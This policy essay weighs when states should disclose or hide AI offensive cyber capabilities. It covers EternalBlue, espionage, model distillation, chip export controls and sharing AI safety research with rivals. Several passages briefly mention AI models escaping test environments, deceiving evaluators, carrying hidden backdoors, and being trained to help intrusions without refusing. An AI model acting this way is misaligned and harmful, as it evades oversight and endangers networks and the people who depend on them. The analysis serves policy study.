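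Thomas Mahnken, who heads a US defence think tank, calls the deliberate release of some military secrets selective disclosure. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, offers five questions for deciding when to do it:

- How important does the opponent think the capability is?
- How will the opponent's bureaucracy react?
- How fast can the opponent counter it?
- How much effort will that take?
- How quickly can the revealing state move on to something better?

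The third and fourth questions overlap with Green and Long's second condition. The last question is particularly relevant to AI because a state that expects a better model in six months loses less by showing its current one.

Mahnken gives several recent examples. China long concealed its new weapons to avoid alarming others, but in 2015 it paraded two new missiles, one for attacking ships and one with the range to reach Guam. It showed many more weapons in 2019. In a March 2018 speech, President Putin used digital animations to present new Russian nuclear delivery systems. The US Air Force revealed its satellites for watching other satellites in high orbit, partly to discourage attacks on American ones. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built a system called Perimetr, which Mahnken likens to the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and for some time told nobody about it.

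These disclosures differ a lot in how much they prove. A missile on a parade lorry may not work, and a state can animate a missile it hasn't built. Mahnken even suggests that the United States could hint at capabilities it does not have, or show off abandoned projects so that rivals waste money on defences. That might work a few times, but it would make Fearon's problem worse by giving rivals a good reason to doubt later announcements, including true ones.

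Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its army had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia in 1870.

### Cyber tools that change hands

Cyber tools seem to be the clearest example of a clandestine capability, because many of them depend on a software flaw that the target can often repair by changing a few lines of code. Max Smeets (2018), in *A Matter of Time*, calls cyber weapons transitory because they can cause harm for only a limited time. Once defenders discover the flaw, the software's supplier issues a repair, and the tool loses its value against everyone who installs the repair. Its builders then have to find another way into those systems.

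Green and Long's conditions therefore predict that states will hide their best cyber tools, and states mostly do, though they sometimes reveal that an operation took place. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) interpreted such American publicity as a costly signal, one that others find easier to believe because the state gives something up to send it. The publicity need not identify the flaw the Americans exploited.

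A target can also capture a cyber tool and reuse it, which it cannot do with a submarine detector. The best-known case is EternalBlue, an exploit (a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw) for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed. *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (Washington Post, 2017) reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

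On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. On 27 June, another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

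EternalBlue spread through a leak, but rivals can also copy a tool after a state uses it. The security company Symantec (2019) reported in *Buckeye* that a Chinese hacking group had used tools of the Equation Group since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Equation Group is researchers' name for hackers widely believed to belong to the NSA. The Chinese group used the tools against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium, among other places. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them from traces of an American attack it had observed. Check Point (2021) described a similar case in *The Story of Jian*, in which a different Chinese group had copied an Equation Group exploit and used it from about 2014. Microsoft repaired the flaw it exploited in 2017, after the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin reported the flaw, which suggests that the Chinese group may have used the exploit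 against a target in the United States.

Both companies inferred the copying from dates and similarities in code, so it remains uncertain how the groups got the tools. But if the companies are right, American attacks gave a rival working weapons without anyone deciding to share them. In Grieco's formula, the attacks increased the rival's gain W as well as reducing the American gain V.

The same cases suggest that cyber tools do not always lose their value quickly. EternalBlue remained usable for the five years that the NSA kept it secret. It did its greatest damage after Microsoft had released a patch, because many organisations had not installed the patch. Long adds that a tool that can get into networks with no internet connection is harder to replace than most, so a state has more reason to hide it.

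### A model that finds the next flaw

An AI model that finds flaws is less fragile than the exploits it produces, because when a rival repairs one flaw, the model can look for another. How much this protects the state depends on how fast the model finds flaws and how fast the rival repairs them.

Suppose that each month the model finds n new flaws in a rival's systems and the rival repairs a fraction r of the flaws the state holds. The state's stock levels off at n/r flaws, when repairs equal discoveries. With 20 new flaws a month and a repair rate of 10%, the state holds 200 flaws, so giving up one to prove its strength uses up 0.5% of the stock. At the same repair rate, a team of human experts that finds one flaw a month would hold only ten, and the same proof would use up 10%.

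The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a state revealing an AI capability may lose much more by alarming its rival than by giving up one exploit. If the announcement frightened the rival into repairing 40% of the flaws each month, the state's stock would fall from 200 to 50. If the rival also used a good model of its own to check its software, the state would find fewer new flaws.

It is uncertain how much an alarmed rival would do to repair its networks. WannaCry suggests that many organisations are slow to install even a free, readily available patch. A government could do better with its most important networks by isolating them, replacing old software and watching for intruders, but this takes time and money. These delays and costs make revealing the capability fairly attractive under Green and Long's second condition.

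An opponent's most useful response to acquisition knowledge is to copy it, and a rival with enough chips and engineers could do that without waiting for any organisation to install repairs. The state also cannot replace this knowledge the way it replaces an exploit, because better methods take new research. The two conditions therefore favour showing what a model can do and hiding how to build it.

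The state still has to convince the rival. It could report a number of serious flaws in widely used software at once and let the suppliers repair them. In the example above, 20 flaws are a tenth of the AI state's stock but twice as many as the human experts have. Such a display is convincing because a state without a strong model could not easily fake it. The repairs would also improve the defences of everyone who uses the software, including the rival.

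The rival could also set up a test network and let the state's model attack it remotely. The rival would learn about the flaws the model used, so the state would want to use only flaws it was willing to lose. An inspection of the state's laboratories would prove more, but *Dual Use Deception* warns that opening up to inspectors can expose other capabilities.

A state could also use the model in an attack and let the victim work out what happened. The victim might then recover the exploit and a record of the intruder's commands, much as the Chinese groups seem to have done. The victim would not get the model weights if the model ran on the attacker's own computers. Installing the model inside the target's network may be the only way to operate there if the network has no internet connection, but it is riskier because the victim could obtain the model.

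### What published tests already reveal

AI companies and government institutes already publish much of this information, mostly for reasons other than deterrence. A company that releases a model often publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks, partly to reassure customers and regulators and partly to advertise. The effect on a foreign government is much the same as if the disclosure were meant to deter it.

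For example, a rival can learn from the published results of the British tests on the Zero Energy network how often the two Astra models succeeded, how long they took and what a successful run cost. Results that strong could persuade a hesitant government to pay for its own attempt. Allison and Herzog raised this danger, and it is now too late to remove it for this level of ability.

The published scores do not show a rival how OpenAI trained the models. A rival that sees the price of $168 for a successful attack learns what running the model costs, but almost nothing about what training it cost. Scores reveal much less about how to build the capability than the test networks would, because a simulated network with an automatic scorer can serve as a practice task for training a model to attack. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret should therefore publish the results but not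 the network.

Published tests also reveal weaknesses. Irregular found Astra no better than its predecessor at evasion, and no one monitored the network in the British tests. A rival's security staff could reasonably conclude that monitoring is still worth paying for. These details help the rival more than a vague announcement would, and they make the capability look less frightening. But without them, the rival would have less reason to believe the scores.

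Independent testing helps a state convince rivals of its capabilities, although a rival may not trust an institute that belongs to one of that state's allies. It can trust its own tests more. When a company sells access to a model, foreign governments can often test it themselves, as the British and American institutes did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Selling access exposes the model to distillation, but it also removes much of the private information that worried Fearon, at least about what commercial models can do. Outsiders still cannot test models that a government keeps to itself, and they cannot learn from published scores which of their networks that government has already entered.

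## How long the knowledge can be kept secret

Hiding a method protects a state only until a rival steals it, buys it or works it out alone. A ten-year delay would justify a lot of effort to keep the secret, but a delay of ten weeks may not justify giving up scientific exchange. The history of nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft suggests long delays, while recent AI models suggest much shorter ones.

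### Skills that are hard to write down

The case for long delays rests largely on tacit knowledge. This is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, so if all the designers retired without training successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

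The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how long it can take to copy a weapon even with excellent instructions. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, which several British scientists had helped to build, but its project also took longer than the American one and ended with a noticeably different design.

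Missing skill only partly explains how long the Soviet bomb took. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, and even a designer who understood the bomb perfectly would have had to wait for it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other things a country needs, including processing plants, money and a test site. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to protect refined designs better than crude ones.

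*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes a similar argument about conventional weapons. It argues that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can easily acquire the laboratories, factories and trained people it needs, and if the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held for industrial countries before the Second World War. In the 1930s, Germany went from no significant aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years. Combat aircraft had hundreds of components then, but about 300,000 by the 2010s. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

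The spy ring around John Walker, which told Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines, also supplied information on how to make quiet American propellers. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and a Norwegian company broke Western export controls by selling the Soviet Union better machines and control equipment. Stolen instructions can thus be of little use for years and then become valuable when the thief obtains the missing equipment.

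Even the original builders can lose a skill. Gilli and Gilli's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) describes an American attempt to renew the warheads on Trident missiles. Nobody could reproduce one of the materials, code-named Fogbank, because the people who had made it in the 1980s had left without recording how. Recovering the method took more than ten years and cost $69 million.

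Gilli and Gilli found that theft helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. Those last problems can be expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the final 10% of the work took 40% of the cost. Gilli and Gilli's study of Chinese aircraft ends in 2018, so it cannot show how long China's difficulties lasted. But their finding about thieves who are almost there matters a great deal for AI.

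### Which parts of AI development are similar

Training a large model also requires skills that outsiders cannot easily learn from a paper. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, notice early when a run is going wrong, and decide whether to stop it. To train a model to carry out attacks, they also need practice tasks that it cannot pass by cheating. Companies publish few details of this work and probably even fewer about failed experiments, so a rival that reads only about the successful method may repeat many of them.

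But some of this knowledge is less secure than a weapon designer's judgement. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has written down and that perhaps nobody can. A good deal of AI engineering knowledge seems to be unwritten but possible to write down, such as which mixture of data worked best. Much of the training method already exists as code, and a spy who obtained the code would have something closer to a working recipe than Fuchs could provide.

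A model's weights have no equivalent in aircraft production, because anyone who copies them has a working model exactly as good as the original, provided they have enough chips to run it. Someone who steals the plans of a fighter still has to build the aircraft.

AI researchers also publish a lot and often change employers. According to Gilli and Gilli, tacit knowledge is best transferred face to face, and an imitator needs access to the people who did the work. A rival that hires an experienced engineer may therefore gain judgement that is missing from stolen files.

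Offensive AI differs most from other modern weapons in how much a rival may already have. A strong civilian AI industry helps a great deal, because a model's skill at attacking networks comes partly from its skill at programming. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian industry no longer helps much with modern weapons, because they need such specialised factories and staff. A country with good civilian AI companies has trained people, data centres and years of experience, so it may well be close to building offensive AI. Learning a single missing detail could save it months, but would be of almost no use to a country that had never trained a large model.

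### How far behind the open models are

The time that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. The strongest models have generally been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and sells access. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, so this lag is also a rough indication of the gap between China and the United States.

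| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. They measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. An earlier analysis by their research group, Epoch AI, found a lag of three months.

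For example, Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so on this comparison the open model was about five months behind. But the plausible range for Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini's is 150.8 to 161.4, so a lag calculated from a single pair of models is very uncertain. The average lag is more useful.

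The average is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago closed models had the score that open models have now. A state considering secrecy wants to know how long its rival will need to match today's best model, which could be longer. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain. If open models improved at the same pace, they would also need about eight months.

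Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a gap measured at four months could be closer to eight. The post adds that private tests can understate open models' abilities, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

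For attacks on networks, the cyber estimates are more relevant. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI tested more than one kind of skill, using both narrow tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened again.

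A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2. In a test that used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 remained far behind the leading American models and could not manage the hardest levels of attack. But it helped with attacks without refusing.

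None of these estimates covers secret state programmes. A government may have a model better than anything on sale, or its rival may have one that has never appeared in a public test. The estimates also start from the date a company released a closed model, although its engineers may have found the method months earlier. Open developers have also had help that a secret programme would not give them. They can read published research, hire people and study the answers of the models they are trying to match. If a government never let outsiders use its model, the lag would probably be longer than four to seven months, provided nobody leaked the method.

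### Three ways the knowledge leaks

Linwei Ding's case shows what espionage can transfer. Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. According to the US Department of Justice, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover this until late 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

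Ding took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that join them into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights. The files could help a company run large training jobs more efficiently if it already has chips and engineers, but copying Google's chips would also require a factory able to make them. In this respect the files resemble the propeller data that Walker's ring gave the Soviet Union.

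Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American arms manufacturer L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of finished tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. The Department of Justice put the company's loss at $35 million. A buyer could use the components until software makers fixed the flaws they exploited. The components would also teach a buyer something about how Trenchant attacks software, though much less than a description of how its staff find new flaws. A similar insider at an AI company could sell training code or weights, which would be much worse for the state that lost them.

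Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, not an insider. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said China takes intellectual property seriously. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, writing that it had not deliberately trained its base model on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it had collected contained many such answers.

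Anthropic can see its own accounts but not what the developers did with the answers, and outsiders cannot fully check either side's claims. Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber attacks. This is plausible because American companies try to make their public models refuse offensive requests, and a developer cannot copy answers it does not get. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training for attacks.

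| Route | What the rival gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, as in Ding's case | Written methods and designs | Equipment and some of the engineers' judgement |
| Insider sale, as in Williams's case | Working tools | The means of finding new flaws |
| Distillation | Answers that teach a model some abilities | The weights, the original methods and any abilities the answers do not show |

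A state can stop distillation of a secret model by giving nobody outside the programme access to it. But the programme still needs staff, so spies and dishonest employees remain a danger. Keeping the group small reduces that danger but may slow progress.

### Controls on chips, models and people

Both governments try to make stolen or independently discovered methods harder to use. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls do not hide any knowledge, but a rival that knows how to train a model must still wait or train a smaller one if it has too few chips. A lack of milling machines held back the Soviet navy in a similar way.

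Chinese companies could partly avoid the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones, and it can cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre.

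Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of such companies. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though American companies that report monthly are exempt. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

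The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, so 750 chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would take 750 chips about seven months. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would take about seven years.

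A company that stayed under the limit would therefore struggle to train a leading model in one rented data centre. It could still rent from several unlinked sites, use chips inside China or smuggle more in. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the limit does less to stop a rival from using stolen weights.

The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had included a control on exports of advanced model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the government had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models. Such an order stops distillation through official accounts from the day it takes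 effect, but it does not affect answers that a rival has already collected. The June order also cut off American users.

China also has AI technology to protect. In 2020 its Ministry of Commerce added several AI technologies, including those that recommend content to users, to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

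A travel warning makes sense if the valuable knowledge is in people's heads, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's work would suggest, while chip controls make more sense if the rival already knows most of the method and mainly lacks equipment. Governments use both, probably because they do not know whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of equipment slows their rivals more.

### What three months of delay are worth

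Suppose a rival would find a method on its own in four months, and the disclosing state considers sharing it after one. Sharing would give up only three months of lead, because after that the rival would have had the method anyway. In general, if the rival would need T months and the state shares after s months, the state gives up T − s months of lead, or nothing if s is larger than T. Training time does not change this difference, because the rival would have to train a model in either case.

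The state will not know T, the time its rival needs to get the knowledge without being told. If the rival is equally likely to need two months or ten, sharing after one month gives up one or nine months of secrecy, which is five on average. Sharing after six months gives up nothing if the rival needs two months and four months of secrecy if it needs ten, which is two on average. Most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the rival is slow, so a state should be wary of relying on the average lag.

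If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a state with a four-month lead would have a model that handled tasks about 1.8 times (2^(4/4.7)) as long as its rival's could. With a one-month lead, the tasks would be about 1.16 times as long. A disclosure that cut the lead from four months to one could reduce it permanently, if the rival used the three months it gained to start work on the next method sooner and both sides then advanced at the same speed.

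A three-month delay is most useful when the state can spend it repairing its own networks. Suppose its model has found 1,000 flaws in them. If the state repairs 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 900 are left after one month and 656 after four. If it repairs 40% a month, 600 are left after one month and 130 after four. The extra three months therefore let the slower state repair 244 flaws and the faster one 470. Anthropic had a similar purpose in April 2026, when it first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software.

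The same three months could be decisive in a war or a crisis. They matter less in quiet times, especially if the rival would need a year to plan a serious attack with the new model. They also matter less if the disclosing state expects to have a much better model soon, or if it has no plan to use the time.

Keeping a secret can be valuable even if the rival is certain to discover it within months. The Soviet Union was going to build a bomb by 1949, but that would hardly have been a good reason for the United States to publish its design in 1945. The argument that secrecy is futile is much stronger for particular pieces of knowledge. A state gains almost nothing by hiding a method that its rival will find next week or that researchers in other countries have already published. It gains more by hiding unusual methods for offensive training, because fewer people work on them and they are less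 likely to appear in public research.

A more serious problem is that the state may not notice when its secret is out. Google took about a year and a half to discover what Ding was doing, and Williams sold tools for three years. A government that believed it had four months left, when its rival already had the method, might put off urgent repairs. It would do better to plan its repairs around the shortest plausible lag.

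## Sharing safety knowledge without sharing offensive knowledge

A state that keeps its attack methods secret may still want its rival's AI to be safe. If the rival's model escaped from a test and spread through foreign networks, or the rival's military system mistook an exercise for an attack, the first state could suffer as much as the rival. It would therefore like to share knowledge that prevents accidents without sharing knowledge that helps an attacker. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

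### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe and worried that someone might use one without the president's permission. The early locks were fairly simple devices that blocked the arming circuit until someone entered the code.

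An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In the early 1960s it gave Moscow basic information about PALs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it did so because both countries had a clear interest in preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons.

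Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep inside the warhead, so that a thief could not bypass them without ruining the weapon. To help another country with such a lock, an engineer needs to know how that country's warhead works, and any American example reveals something about an American warhead.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, studied when the United States shared such technology and when it didn't. (He is not the Google engineer Linwei Ding.) He compared four cases:

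| Recipient | Period | Type of help | Contact between weapons scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little needed | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

Ding argues that simple safety methods are easier to share than complex ones. A government can explain a simple lock in a speech or a short document. Complex methods involve tacit knowledge, so scientists from both countries have to work together and ask each other detailed questions. Any answer might expose a weapon secret. Scientists who have worked together for years trust each other more and have a better idea of what they can safely discuss. Without that history, a government is likely to refuse to share complex methods.

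American and Russian scientists had such a history. In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists took part in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured one of the other's underground nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the laboratories built on these contacts, and from 1994 a formal programme covered the safety and security of warheads. The scientists agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs.

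American and Chinese laboratories also began an exchange in the mid-1990s, with little earlier contact to build on. The exchange ended in 1999, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It paid for training and security equipment in Pakistan but held back its more advanced warhead locks. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American parts in their warheads might contain a hidden off switch.

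### Political cost and proliferation

Other scholars attribute these decisions to their political cost or to the risk of nuclear proliferation. But political cost does not explain why the United States helped the Soviet Union, its bitterest enemy, in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, yet in the 1990s refused China, with which relations were much less hostile.

Concern about proliferation better explains the case of Pakistan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so help with its warheads could have looked like a reward for building them. This explanation fits China less well, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), like Ding, concludes that a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with both countries, even though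 circumstances tended to favour it.

Four cases with the same supplier are not enough to establish which explanation is right, though, and the explanations overlap. The 1999 spying scandal made cooperation with China politically difficult, partly by cutting off contact between scientists. Russia received complex help when it was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington. A leading AI state is actively competing with its rivals, and in none of the four cases did a state share complex safety methods with a rival under those conditions.

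If Ding is right, the United States could share simple AI safety measures with China now but would find it hard to share complex ones. The two governments have little official contact even on nuclear security. They opened a joint training centre for it outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still meet, most recently in July 2026. AI researchers have more contact through joint publications, but these researchers may not be the people who build offensive models or would have to make them safe.

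### Four risks of cooperation

AI safety research has its own equivalent of the advanced lock, in that some of it cannot be explained without also explaining how to build a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state takes when it works with a rival on such research:

- **Advancing capabilities worldwide.** The research may make everyone's AI more capable, including in dangerous ways. A state that would have preferred to be the only one with the improvement loses that advantage.
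- **Helping the rival differentially.** The rival may gain more than the disclosing state, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it receives for the project. In Grieco's formula, its gain W would exceed the disclosing state's gain V.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
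- **Creating opportunities for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides will use, or misuse resources it received for the project.

The risk of advancing capabilities often comes from capability externalities, which are side effects of safety research that improve an AI system's general ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and stop them from giving dangerous answers.

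A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the original model to give answers with high scores.

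People may prefer an answer because it refuses to help a burglar, but also because it is correct, is clear or does what they asked. Training a model on their choices improves all of these qualities at once. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The method also works whatever the developer rewards. RAND points out that the method can teach a model the values of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as those of Americans. A military developer could reward answers that help with an intrusion and penalise refusals. Companies everywhere already know the basic method, so keeping it secret would no longer prevent this. But the risk would be a reason to hesitate before sharing an unpublished improvement, even one that a safety team invented.

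Other externalities are harder to foresee. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly to check whether it is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. These designs were no safer but needed fewer resources, which is most useful to developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. Publishing such a discovery can therefore help a rival more than the state it came from.

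### Safer systems that people use more

Safety knowledge can also increase danger without making a model more capable. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. American officials similarly worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it were more confident of controlling them.

Suppose a rival uses an unreliable AI system in 10 military units, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents per year is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The disclosing state then shares a method that halves the chance of an accident. If the rival still uses the system in 10 units, the expected number falls to 0.1. But if the rival now trusts the system enough to use it in 30 units, the expected number rises to 0.3, and the rival also has a stronger army. In this example, sharing reduces expected accidents only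 if the rival uses the system in fewer than 20 units.

Whether a rival would expand its use of a system once it became safer probably depends on why it had been holding back. A government that feared accidents would do so, while one that lacked money or trained staff might not. A state could reduce the problem by sharing safety methods for systems that the rival already uses everywhere.

### How four areas of research compare

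Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of AI safety research against their four risks. None of the ratings is higher than moderate.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival differentially | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
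| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims, such as a company's claim that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Rivals can use them without revealing much else, because the two sides can decide beforehand what to check. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. Its members could fly over each other's territory, but only in unarmed aircraft with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so they saw little beyond what they had agreed to show each other. Similarly, a method that measures computing power need not reveal how the developer used it.

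Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its chips and security systems, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing checking methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures that set out, for example, when to test a model, what counts as an incident and whom to tell about it. They do best in the ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two sides may also share some concerns. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a Chinese framework whose listed risks include models deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments. The framework is only guidance, but a common protocol could start from risks like these. Protocols can still do some harm, since countries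 have used international standards to favour their own companies.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. A partner could use a shared computer centre to train an offensive model, although the other users might notice. Software that only runs tests and records the results is much less risky.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for ways to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later made this instruction standard. If testers share a technique like that with a rival, they give it a way to improve its own models. Sharing the test also gives the rival a score to aim for.

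Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't rule out the other two. RAND, however, thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting instead of technical subjects. That seems too strict, because it would probably exclude research on verification, and without that research neither side could check the other's promises about computing power.

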